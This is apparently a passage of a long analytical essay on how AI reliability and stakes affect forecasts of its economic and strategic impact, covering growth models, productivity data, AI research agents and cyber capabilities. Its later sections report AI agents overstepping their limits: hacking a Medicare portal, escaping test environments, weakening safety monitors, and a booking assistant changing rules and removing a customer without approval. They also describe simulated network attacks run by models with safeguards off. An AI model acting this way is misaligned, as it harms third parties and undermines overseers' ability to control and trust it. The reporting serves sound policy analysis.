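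Effective coverage can be high even when the gain in output is small. A conversation that Anthropic matches to "deliver lectures" may have helped a teacher prepare a lecture without making the lecture any shorter. The measure also leaves out how much time each success saves. Radiologists score high on it, but Anthropic estimated in November that AI saves only about 20% of the time spent checking diagnostic images, because experts already do it quickly. If checking images filled 60% of a radiologist's day and Claude succeeded at 80% of it, effective coverage would be 48%, but the radiologist would save less than a tenth of the day.

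## Do forecasts of AI's economic impact overstate it?

Forecasts that add up task savings across the whole economy vary widely. The lowest has AI adding less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth over a decade, and the highest has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, compared with about 2% today. None of the forecasters below counts the harm from mistakes as a cost, and only one lowers his estimate because some work is hard for AI to learn. The lowest forecasts now look too low, mainly because they rest on evidence from 2023, while the highest depend on growth that nobody has yet seen.

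### Acemoglu's four numbers

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Using Hulten's theorem, he multiplied four estimates: the share of the economy made up of tasks exposed to AI (about 20%), the share of those tasks that firms will find worthwhile to automate within ten years (23%), the reduction in labour costs when a task is automated (27%), and labour's share of the task's cost (about 54%).

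The 27% is the average of two early experiments, one with customer support agents (14%) and one with people doing short pieces of professional writing (40%). Acemoglu calls such tasks easy to learn, because it is fairly clear what a good result looks like. In hard-to-learn tasks, such as his example of finding the cause of a patient's persistent cough, success depends on context and there is no objective measure of it. He assumes that AI saves about a quarter as much on hard tasks as on easy ones, which lowers the forecast to less than 0.53%.

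Hard-to-learn tasks aren't the same as high-stakes ones. Choosing between two slogans is hard to learn in Acemoglu's sense but nearly harmless to get wrong, while counting sponges after an operation is easy to learn, and a miscount can kill the patient. The two categories overlap because work without a clear measure of success is also hard to check.

The discount for hard tasks also matters less than the attention it gets suggests, because it removes only a fifth of the total. Even if AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the forecast would fall only to about 0.49%. The forecast is low because of its other inputs, three of which are now out of date.

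The exposure figure comes from ratings that Eloundou and colleagues collected in 2023, before AI agents could do software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision systems. Firms often had to build those systems themselves, whereas they can rent a general-purpose model. However, Li and colleagues later estimated that automating with their own systems would benefit firms for only 11% of visual work. The experiments behind the 27% used models from 2022 or earlier. A later experiment, used in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found a saving of about 45%.

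Replacing these inputs one after another gives a rough idea of how much they matter:

| Input | Acemoglu | Newer value | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed | 20% | 40% | 1.3% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.9% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 45% | 4.8% |

The 50% is a guess, and experiments tend to leave out the checking people do afterwards, so 4.8% is more a generous estimate than a central one. It is still seven times Acemoglu's figure. Over ten years it comes to about half a percentage point a year, slightly less than the lowest of Anthropic's adjusted estimates.

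Acemoglu kept his estimate of a 0.66% productivity gain over ten years when *Economic Policy* published the paper in 2025. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel had questioned some of his inputs and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times his annual figure.

### Penn Wharton's forecast

The best-known mid-range forecast is Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, published in September 2025 by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. He expects total factor productivity and GDP to be 1.5% higher in 2035 than they would be without AI, almost 3% higher in 2055 and 3.7% higher in 2075.

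Arnon follows Acemoglu's method but starts with 40% of the economy exposed to AI instead of 20%. The difference comes from how he interprets the same ratings, not from a belief that AI is more capable. Both use ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five bands by how much of each task AI could do. The middle band, scored 0.5, covers tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half of the task and left the band out. Arnon used the band's definition and counted these tasks at 70%. He also gave the next band up a weight of 95% instead of 75%.

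Like Acemoglu, Arnon assumes that firms will eventually automate 23% of exposed tasks, which amounts to just under 10% of GDP. He assumes this share of GDP will grow to about 15% over two decades, while the average saving in labour costs grows from 25% to 40%. He bases the pace of adoption on earlier technologies, such as the commercial web and cloud computing. On these assumptions, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to annual growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and about 0.2 at its peak in 2032. Its contribution then fades to almost nothing in the long run, because the gain comes from adopting AI and most firms will have done so.

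People have adopted AI faster than the earlier technologies in Arnon's comparison, which took about ten years to reach 40% to 50% of workers. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, generative AI reached 45% of US workers by May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT launched. Many of them use it for only a few tasks, so this doesn't mean that the gains Arnon forecasts have already arrived. Faster adoption would bring those gains sooner but wouldn't increase their eventual total.

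Arnon makes no separate allowance for high-stakes work. He estimates that AI could do 90% to 99% of the work in more than a quarter of US jobs with minimal oversight. In high-stakes jobs, however, the oversight may cost more than the rest of the work. He also says his projections leave out changes in product quality, including declines. If a hospital used AI to write worse discharge letters at lower cost, the change would therefore count as a gain.

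### What if AI does some tasks for nothing?

Acemoglu and Arnon assume that savings on individual tasks are small enough to be added together. Growth economists have asked what happens if machines do some tasks in unlimited quantities at almost no cost while people still do the rest.

In the basic model, which Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out in 2019, machines take over more and more tasks, but the economy still needs some of every task. Spending therefore shifts towards the tasks machines can't do, and growth comes to depend on how quickly people get better at them. But if machines take over every task, including research, growth can accelerate without limit.

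Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turned this into numbers. They call the tasks weak links, since too little of any one of them limits everything else. Suppose that AI does an infinite amount of the tasks that now make up a share s of GDP, and that nothing else changes. GDP is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3:

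| Share of GDP that AI does without limit | GDP compared with today, σ = 0.3 | GDP compared with today, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly all software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| 33% (roughly half of all pay) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |

The second row is meant to stand for all the work that someone could do remotely on a computer. Infinite amounts of it would make the country about a fifth richer. (Jones and Tonetti print 18%, but their formula gives 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises a later essay by Charles Jones, reports 19% as the gain from automating half of all inputs. Half would give 35%.)

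The largest GDP gains from automation come late. With an elasticity of 0.3, raising the automated share of work from 95% to 99% adds more to GDP than the first 95 points did, so when half of work is automated, far less than half of the potential GDP gain has arrived.

If firms automate error-tolerant tasks first, the work left at the end will be mostly high-stakes or physical. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A mistake in any of these can hurt someone. Leaving out the hard tasks reduces the gain by about a quarter in Acemoglu's sum, but it can eliminate nearly all of the gain in a weak-link model.

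However, "nothing else changes" is a strong assumption, because it means that the people whose work AI takes over do nothing afterwards. Suppose machines, office workers and everyone else each account for a third of GDP, and AI takes over all the office work. If the office workers could move into the remaining jobs and do them equally well, GDP would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Most accountants can't quickly become electricians, so the actual increase would be somewhere in between. The table also uses shares of GDP, which can be much smaller than headline shares of tasks.

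### From weak links to a forecast

The history of computing gives the weak-link argument some support. In an essay summarised by Conversable Economist, Charles Jones points out that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, roughly its average since 1870. Conversable Economist suggests that electricity, engines and computers may be what kept growth at 2%, in which case AI may be needed just to maintain that rate.

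Jones and Tonetti argue that most past growth came from using machines for more and more tasks. A firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do across US private business. On this view, automating an error-tolerant task that AI has just started doing may bring little gain this year but a large one in ten years.

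Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its subsequent TFP growth. This estimate requires knowing which tasks firms had automated in each period. No record of that exists, so they asked ChatGPT to construct one. When they halve ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation, the yearly advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and their argument largely fails.

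They then simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. In the second, the high forecast, every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

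These figures come from the March 2026 draft. The abstract of the February version, which Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduces, put the slow case at 19% above trend in 2060. By July, Charles Jones was presenting a version of the fast case called "Moore's Law everywhere", in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Within a few months, the slow forecast fell by about a third and the fast one rose by about a third, which suggests that neither is firm.

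Bayesian Investor thinks even 13% is too low and expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. An economy growing at 30% doubles in under three years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint.

The pace of automation seems to matter more for the next few decades than whether people keep some tasks forever. Jones and Tonetti ran their slow simulation under three assumptions: machines eventually take over every task, they never take over 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths look the same for about 75 years. In the fast simulation, they diverge around the middle of this century.

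The fast simulation is also easier to test, because it starts with income per person growing by 4.2% a year. US business output has grown by about 2.7% a year since late 2019, and by less than that per person. This suggests that machines across the economy have not yet begun to improve the way computers have.

### What a count of today's tasks misses

Task shares describe the work that people do now, so they can miss a good part of what AI changes.

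When a task becomes cheaper, people may want more of it. The newsletter Noahpinion observed in September 2026 that software developers make up a growing share of US employment even though AI writes more and more of their code, and that the US has about as many translators as it did in 2022. A forecaster who only subtracted the hours AI could save would have expected both groups to shrink. However, some of the extra work may be what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks", such as translating menus that nobody reads, which add hardly anything to output.

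AI may also lead to products and firms that don't exist yet, and a list of today's tasks can't include the work they would create. Esposito and Zhang show how much this mattered for computers. US firms that opened in 1978 or later had 42% of all payroll jobs by 1998, while firms that were already operating before then had lost 5.7 million jobs. They also cite an estimate that about 60% of US workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940.

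There are early signs of something similar. Some studies find that new firm creation has risen 10% to 20% in industries where AI can do much of the work of starting a business. But these studies count applications and registrations, and AI also makes it easier to register a business that never sells anything. Esposito and Zhang, who work for the AI company micro1, accept that the rise hasn't yet appeared in payroll data. Their historical evidence also weakens with time. Older firms clearly lost jobs in the industries where computers automated most, but it is much less clear that new firms there made up for those losses.

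Firms can reorganise work around AI, as factories once did around electric motors. In a US Census Bureau survey cited by Noahpinion, 44% of firms using AI said it helped with work an employee already did, 10% said it did a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it introduced a task nobody had done before. Counting each firm once, slightly more reported new tasks than tasks taken over from employees.

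Noahpinion's examples of new tasks for software engineers include deciding what to ask AI to write and verifying that it writes what they want. Verification is good for employment because it gives people work, but it is also labor that using AI requires, so counting it as a benefit for output would be a mistake.

Some of the checking is done by people who aren't paid for it. Suppose a help desk answers 1,000 queries a day at six minutes each, which takes 100 staff hours. If AI handles 600 of them, staff hours fall to 40 and the firm's output per hour rises by 150%. But if one in five of the customers who dealt with the AI then spends 20 minutes sorting out a wrong answer, customers lose 40 hours a day. Including their time, the queries take 80 hours instead of 100, so output per hour rises by 25%. Official productivity statistics count only the staff's hours.

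The statistics also omit some benefits. According to Conversable Economist, medical research may be worth more than all of AI's effects on growth if it gives people now alive decades of extra healthy life. GDP would include spending on the drugs but hardly any of the value of the extra years.

The biggest omission from the low forecasts is AI's effect on research. Benjamin Jones, in *AI in Research & Development*, argues that faster discovery could become AI's most important economic effect, since new ideas raise living standards over the long run. Arnon says his projections leave out AI's effect on innovation. But including research doesn't guarantee a high forecast. Jones and Tonetti let AI automate research, and their slow case is still slow, because research has weak links of its own. Charles Jones (2026) gives an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where he notes that computers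 can invert matrices very quickly, but somebody must still decide which matrix to invert.

Finally, the shares describe AI at its current reliability. If failure rates keep halving as Mertens and colleagues project, Acemoglu's discount for hard tasks should shrink, and work that now needs a full check will need a lighter one. In a weak-link model, most of the economic gains come from this improvement. This part of the forecast also has the least evidence behind it, because rules, insurance and the difficulty of proving a low error rate could keep people in the job after AI is good enough to do it.

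### Can the productivity figures settle it?

US output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau had earlier reported 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Productivity growth has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947.

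How much of this could be AI depends on what growth would have been without it. If the normal rate is 1.5%, there are 0.9 percentage points to explain. If it is 2.2%, there are only 0.2. Here is what the forecasts would have led someone to expect for 2026:

| Forecast | Extra growth in 2026, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | under 0.07 |
| Arnon | between 0.01 and 0.09 |
| Acemoglu's sum with newer inputs | about 0.5 |
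| Aghion and Bunel | about 0.7 |
| Anthropic's unadjusted estimate | 1.8 |
| Jones and Tonetti's fast case | more than 2 |

The middle rows spread a ten-year gain evenly, but a real gain would probably start smaller. Even so, the data are evidence against the last two rows as descriptions of 2026, though they don't distinguish between the others. Anthropic's figure could still be right for later years, since it assumes adoption across the whole economy.

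The low forecasts are almost impossible to test this way. The revision from 2.1% to 2.4% was larger than the most Arnon forecasts AI will add in any year. Earlier in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which helped raise average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. Single quarters are even less reliable, and people with opposing views of AI could each find one to support them. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz's *US worker productivity first quarter 2026 revised lower* (2026), and at 4.9% in the third, the fastest since 2020.

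Data centres make the figures harder to interpret. When a company builds one, the construction counts towards GDP whether or not anyone ever puts the computers to good use, though imported chips don't count because GDP excludes imports. The data centre also raises output per hour later, because the economy has more equipment for each hour of work. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of income in private business at 42%, so each extra 1% of equipment per hour would raise output per hour by about 0.4%, even if no worker got better at any task. TFP excludes this effect, but the quarterly figures are for output per hour.

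Some of the recent growth may therefore reflect spending on AI rather than savings from using it. The forecasts above are about those savings, so they could be too high even while AI is raising GDP.

The bureau also reports that workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Machines taking over tasks from people would be expected to lower this share, but so would high profits for any other reason. A lower share also doesn't show that total output has risen.

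### Jobs in exposed occupations

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). If that is happening, job losses should appear first in occupations where AI can do most of the work. If AI instead mainly takes over tasks where mistakes matter little, most of those occupations should survive with a different mix of work.

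Arnon found that employment in jobs AI could do entirely fell sharply in 2024 and ended 0.75% below its 2021 level. These are only about 1% of US jobs, so the decline since 2021 is something like 12,000 people. In occupations where AI could do 90% to 99% of the work, employment had grown more slowly since 2022 but had not fallen.

Later evidence shows little damage to jobs overall. In September 2026, the share of Americans of prime working age who had jobs was still close to its record high, according to Noahpinion. Hartley and colleagues, also cited by Noahpinion, found that people in more exposed occupations are more afraid of losing their jobs to AI but no more likely to have lost them. Esposito and Zhang compared industries up to the first quarter of 2026 and found that exposure to language models made no difference to how many jobs employers created or cut.

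That last result does not favour the sceptics, because Esposito and Zhang's own model, in which AI changes work a great deal, predicts the same thing. In the model, a large gain in efficiency that arrived overnight would cut hours of paid work by 4.6% at once. If firms adopted it over seven years, hours would dip by only a quarter of a percent before recovering, which is too little to detect in national statistics. The losses that researchers have found are concentrated among young workers, such as software developers aged 22 to 25, and an average across an occupation can hide them.

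Data centres also affect the job figures. Noahpinion quotes an estimate by The Economist that AI has created about a million US jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 lay-offs that employers have blamed on it since mid-2023. About 320,000 of the new jobs are in five industries that build and equip data centres, including electrical contracting. Many of the pay rises are large, but these gains come from building AI rather than using it. Forecasts based on task savings don't cover them, so a change in the job total if building slows wouldn't show whether those forecasts were right.

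### Have people's tasks changed?

If AI is taking over tasks within jobs, workers should notice before it shows up in the statistics. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, looked for signs of this in a survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. On average, 12% used generative AI for work, ranging by country from under 3% to about a quarter.

People who use AI may work in jobs that were changing anyway, which makes AI's effect hard to isolate. To address this, Henseke compared computer users in similar occupations across countries with different rates of AI adoption. He found no detectable effect of adoption on whether workers said that new technology had removed some of their tasks or added others.

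The interviews took place mostly in the first half of 2024, so the study provides little evidence about agents or about how firms have reorganised since. At 12% adoption, forecasters who expected a revolution and those who expected no effect would both have predicted a result close to zero. The result does count against the idea that chatbots changed the content of jobs as soon as people started using them.

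Studies of AI users find small changes. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 8% of workers who used chatbots had entirely new tasks as a result, rising to 17% where the employer encouraged AI use. Most of the time saved went into other work, with no effect so far on earnings or hours. In an experiment by Dillon and colleagues, office workers who got Microsoft's AI assistant spent less time on email but otherwise did the same tasks. Email assistance is among the most error-tolerant uses of automation, but a forecaster who counted the hours it saved would also need to know how workers used them.

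## Does the same discount apply to strategic impact?

AI's strategic impact means its effects on the pace of research, on security, and on the relative power of firms and states. If AI saves office workers an hour a week on email, national income may rise a little, but the balance of power between countries stays the same. Some other uses barely affect national income but could matter a great deal to governments.

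A task's strategic impact need not match the wages paid for it, which forecasters use to decide how much the task counts. At its wartime peak, Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, employed about 10,000 people, less than 0.1% of the workforce. Making them ten times as fast would hardly have changed a forecast based on wages. A discount for low stakes can therefore make sense for output but be wrong for strategic impact. The discount is most misleading in research and cyberattacks, where people can often fail many times and still benefit from one success.

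### Research can tolerate a lot of failure

When an AI can keep trying until its work passes a reliable check, the average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt and its check divided by the success rate, as in the chaining example. Suppose an AI can attempt a mathematical proof for $20 and succeeds 1% of the time. If it writes proofs in a language that a computer can check for almost nothing, a correct proof costs about $2,000. If a mathematician has to spend two days checking each attempt, at $500 a day, a correct proof costs $102,000. An AI that fails 99% of the time could be very useful in the first case and useless in the second.

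Ordinary written proofs are closer to the second case. When OpenAI published examples of GPT-5 helping scientists, it warned that the model sometimes invented plausible-looking proofs and that experts still had to supervise it. Checking a proof by computer removes most of that work, but it confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. Someone still has to make sure the statement is the one mathematicians care about.

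Few other fields can check results so easily and reliably. A chemist may need years of trials to learn that a promising drug doesn't work. AI research is in between, because researchers can test many ideas by training a small model and looking at its score.

### How much AI research do agents do?

OpenAI estimates how often its researchers' AI agents complete a task without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

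| Time the task would take a person | Done unaided in March 2026 | Done unaided in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. If they have learned which tasks agents handle well, the success rate could rise even without better models.

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and at 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. We can't infer much about stakes from these rates. A false alarm during a training run wastes a few minutes, while a missed fault could waste weeks of computing, and the 21% of monitoring tasks that failed may include both. Bad serving code could affect every user, or it could fail its first test and do no harm.

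*Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. But as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes, OpenAI has not shown that this produces 3.1 times as much science, and its computing power grew at the same time.

In a survey in OpenAI's November report, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents. Suppose research output is A × C^a × S^(1−a), where C is computing power, S is staff and A is the boost from agents. If either loss would exactly cancel the boost, then 0.7^a = 0.6^(1−a). This gives a ≈ 0.59 and A ≈ 1.23, so the agents raise output by about 23%. The answers were hypothetical and other formulas are possible, so the true figure could be quite different. But the calculation shows how researchers could value agents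 highly and still expect them to add much less than the agents' hours suggest.

### Will computing power or judgement hold research back?

OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become bottlenecks, as in the weak-link models of growth. It also expects computing power to limit progress. Suppose a lab's staff can write 80 experiments a week and its chips can run 100. If agents double the number written to 160, the lab can still run only 100, which is 25% more than before.

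People who expect faster progress can reply that agents may also reduce the compute that experiments need, for instance by writing more efficient code or testing ideas on smaller models. Agents could also help the lab choose better experiments, which takes judgement. So far, people seem to do most of that work. High-level planning is still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produce, and people decide which ideas to pursue and which systems to scale up. Between January and July, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

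This looks like "low stakes first" within a single laboratory. A failed small experiment costs little, while a failed full-size training run could cost many millions of dollars, and people still decide whether to start one. But agents may also be worse at judgement. In Epoch AI's tests, models tended to rely on their first attempts and to prefer their own work to better work by people. If poor judgement is the reason, better models could take over these decisions fairly quickly, but if the reason is the size of the possible loss, labs will also want to see a long record of good decisions first.

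Some evidence suggests that progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) measures how badly 13 OpenAI models released since 2022 predict unfamiliar text from OpenAI's own codebase. This error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

Agents probably didn't cause the trend to change in February, though they may have done more to sustain the improvement. The models released that month must have taken months to develop, and OpenAI's median researcher was still using agents only modestly at the start of the year. Agents' total running time didn't overtake human working time until June. Larger training runs or more code in the training data could also have produced the improvement.

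Even a large speed-up in research might not be AI's main economic effect. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the economy. They pointed out that, by official estimates, private research and development added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. They also argued that research jobs require so many skills that an AI able to do all of them could already do most other office jobs. And they expected a shortage of computing power to limit how far AI could improve itself.

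Their argument is fairly convincing about output, though some economists think research contributes far more, since ideas spread beyond the firms that pay for them. It is less convincing about strategy. A lab or an army can gain an advantage from a six-month lead over its rivals even if the lead adds nothing noticeable to GDP, and agents don't have to do a researcher's whole job to provide that lead. Broad automation would also have strategic effects, though, because a country that produces more can afford more chips and weapons.

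### Attackers can afford to fail

Someone who breaks into computer networks also needs only one success, while the defenders need every part of the network to hold. If a network has 50 possible ways in, and each is independently secure with a probability of 99%, there is only about a 61% chance that all of them are secure. Defence is therefore a lot like an O-ring process, while attack is more like writing slogans and keeping the best. A successful attack can shut down a hospital, and a failed attempt may cost the attacker a few dollars of computing.

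The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. AISI reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. No company would hire an accountant who got its taxes right only 30% of the time, but an attacker with that success rate would have a 97% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts.

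In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into a much better protected simulated network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

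The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop people from using them for hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

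For an attacker, going from no successes to three in ten matters more than going from three in ten to ten in ten, which only cuts the average number of attempts needed from about three to one. Measures that overstate AI's usefulness as an employee can therefore be about right for its usefulness as an attacker. Examples include METR's 50% time horizons and the results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security assessment in which the model solved 20 of 22 narrow hacking challenges at least once. Succeeding at least once is roughly what an attacker needs, though it would be far too low a standard for a pharmacist.

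Reliability matters to attackers too when defenders are good at detecting failed attempts. Suppose each failure has a 20% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. An attacker with a 5% chance of success on each attempt eventually gets in only about 21% of the time, compared with about 68% for an attacker with a 30% chance. AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks have had neither active defenders nor penalties for setting off alerts.

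Detection has limits, though. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes tests by the US cybersecurity agency in which one organisation's security staff isolated, within 20 minutes, the three computers the testers had broken into. When the tests resumed on the assumption that an intruder was already inside, the testers still found ways to reach privileged systems. A real intruder would first have had to find another way in, but could have kept looking or moved on to another organisation.

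Defenders can also use AI in error-tolerant ways. They can search their own software for flaws repeatedly, and a failed search does little harm. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said its own AI was integral to detecting and investigating a breach by agents in July, Scientific American reported. But defenders have to install the fixes, and a faulty fix can bring down a live system, as CrowdStrike's did, while attackers don't have to keep the victim's computers running.

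The safeguards on the leading models may also help for only a limited time, because people can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models in hacking ability, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI warns that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the best models' more recent jumps. If they do, any capable criminal will be able to run a model with the abilities measured in the "safeguards off" condition.

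### How access creates stakes

The Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own agents, and another OpenAI agent caused an incident while doing much duller work. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was researching medical spending on 19 June without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the server's internal files and settings and created a small test file there. The government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

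OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records or deleted anything, so the direct harm seems to have been small. But nobody caught the error in time to stop it. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. The email went unnoticed in a public inbox for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

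The stakes of a task depend on what the AI can reach and what it can do there, as well as on the work itself. If the agent researching medical spending could only have read a folder of published spreadsheets, its worst mistake would have been a wrong figure in a report. But it could send requests to outside servers, and it knew how to exploit a weakness in one. "Research medical spending" still looks very safe on a list of tasks because the description doesn't mention that access, and a count of automated tasks leaves it out too.

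Even if a routine task went this badly wrong only once in ten million runs, a company with billions of runs would still have hundreds of such incidents. California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped their testing environments, according to EconoTimes. Even if Anthropic's finding that most agent actions carry little risk is accurate, almost all of the harm could come from the rare exceptions.

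The same thing can happen when the stakes are trivial. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence agency, describes an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. It changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it. The loss was a place in a gym class, but an assistant that behaved the same way with access to a hospital's appointment system could do much more harm.

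Some kinds of access raise the stakes of other tasks too. In October, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. A bug in a monitoring system makes every task the system monitors riskier, because people are less likely to notice an agent's mistakes.

Accidents can also slow down research. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. For two weeks, it paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, after signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, it moved work on that model into more secure environments. The share of chips for Astra-class models then fell by a further 59.2% in a week, but increased use on other models made up for about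 85% of the drop. The restrictions seem to have changed what OpenAI worked on more than how much work it did.

Firms can lower the stakes by giving agents less access, but that also makes them less useful. An agent that can only read copied files can't fix a broken server. As agents do more valuable work, they are likely to get more access, and it will be harder to judge from their task descriptions how much harm they could do.

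### Command and diplomacy

The "low stakes first" pattern should hold best in command and diplomacy, where mistakes can be extremely harmful and feedback is slow. An officer may learn months later that a strike hit the wrong house, or may never find out. Armed forces keep much of their use of AI secret, so the public evidence is thin. In the publicly known cases, AI does a lot of supporting work, and people formally make the decisions.

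In February 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that US national security agencies were using Claude for work such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons, partly because he thought today's models were not reliable enough. The US State Department has given its diplomats a chatbot for tasks such as summarising and translating. In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

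But supporting work can be as high-stakes as the decision it supports. If an AI summary of an intelligence report leaves out the one line that casts doubt on the rest, the minister who reads it may make a bad decision, even though the decision is entirely theirs. The number of decisions that people still make is therefore a poor measure of how much AI affects those decisions.

A person's approval can also involve very little checking. In 2024 six intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time, and one said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. If the 37,000 and 10% figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database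 for cross-referencing intelligence.

If the officers' account is accurate, an army used an error-prone system for one of the highest-stakes tasks there is. The cut-off rule can explain this. A firm that doesn't pay for the harm it causes will automate sooner than one that does, and so will an army that gives little weight to the people it kills by mistake.

Armies also have reason to accept mistakes when a failed attempt is cheap. Small attack drones often miss because jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in 2025 that software that steers Ukrainian drones on their final approach had raised their hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. A 75% success rate would be terrible for a surgeon, but a miss costs the army only a cheap drone. The hit rate doesn't measure how often drones hit the wrong person, which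 is a different kind of error.

Governments may never have enough cases to find out how reliable an AI is for strategic decisions. Lijo calculates that it takes 149 error-free cases in a row to show that an error rate is below 2%. A government that faced two serious crises a year would need about 75 years to collect them, and the model would have changed many times by then.

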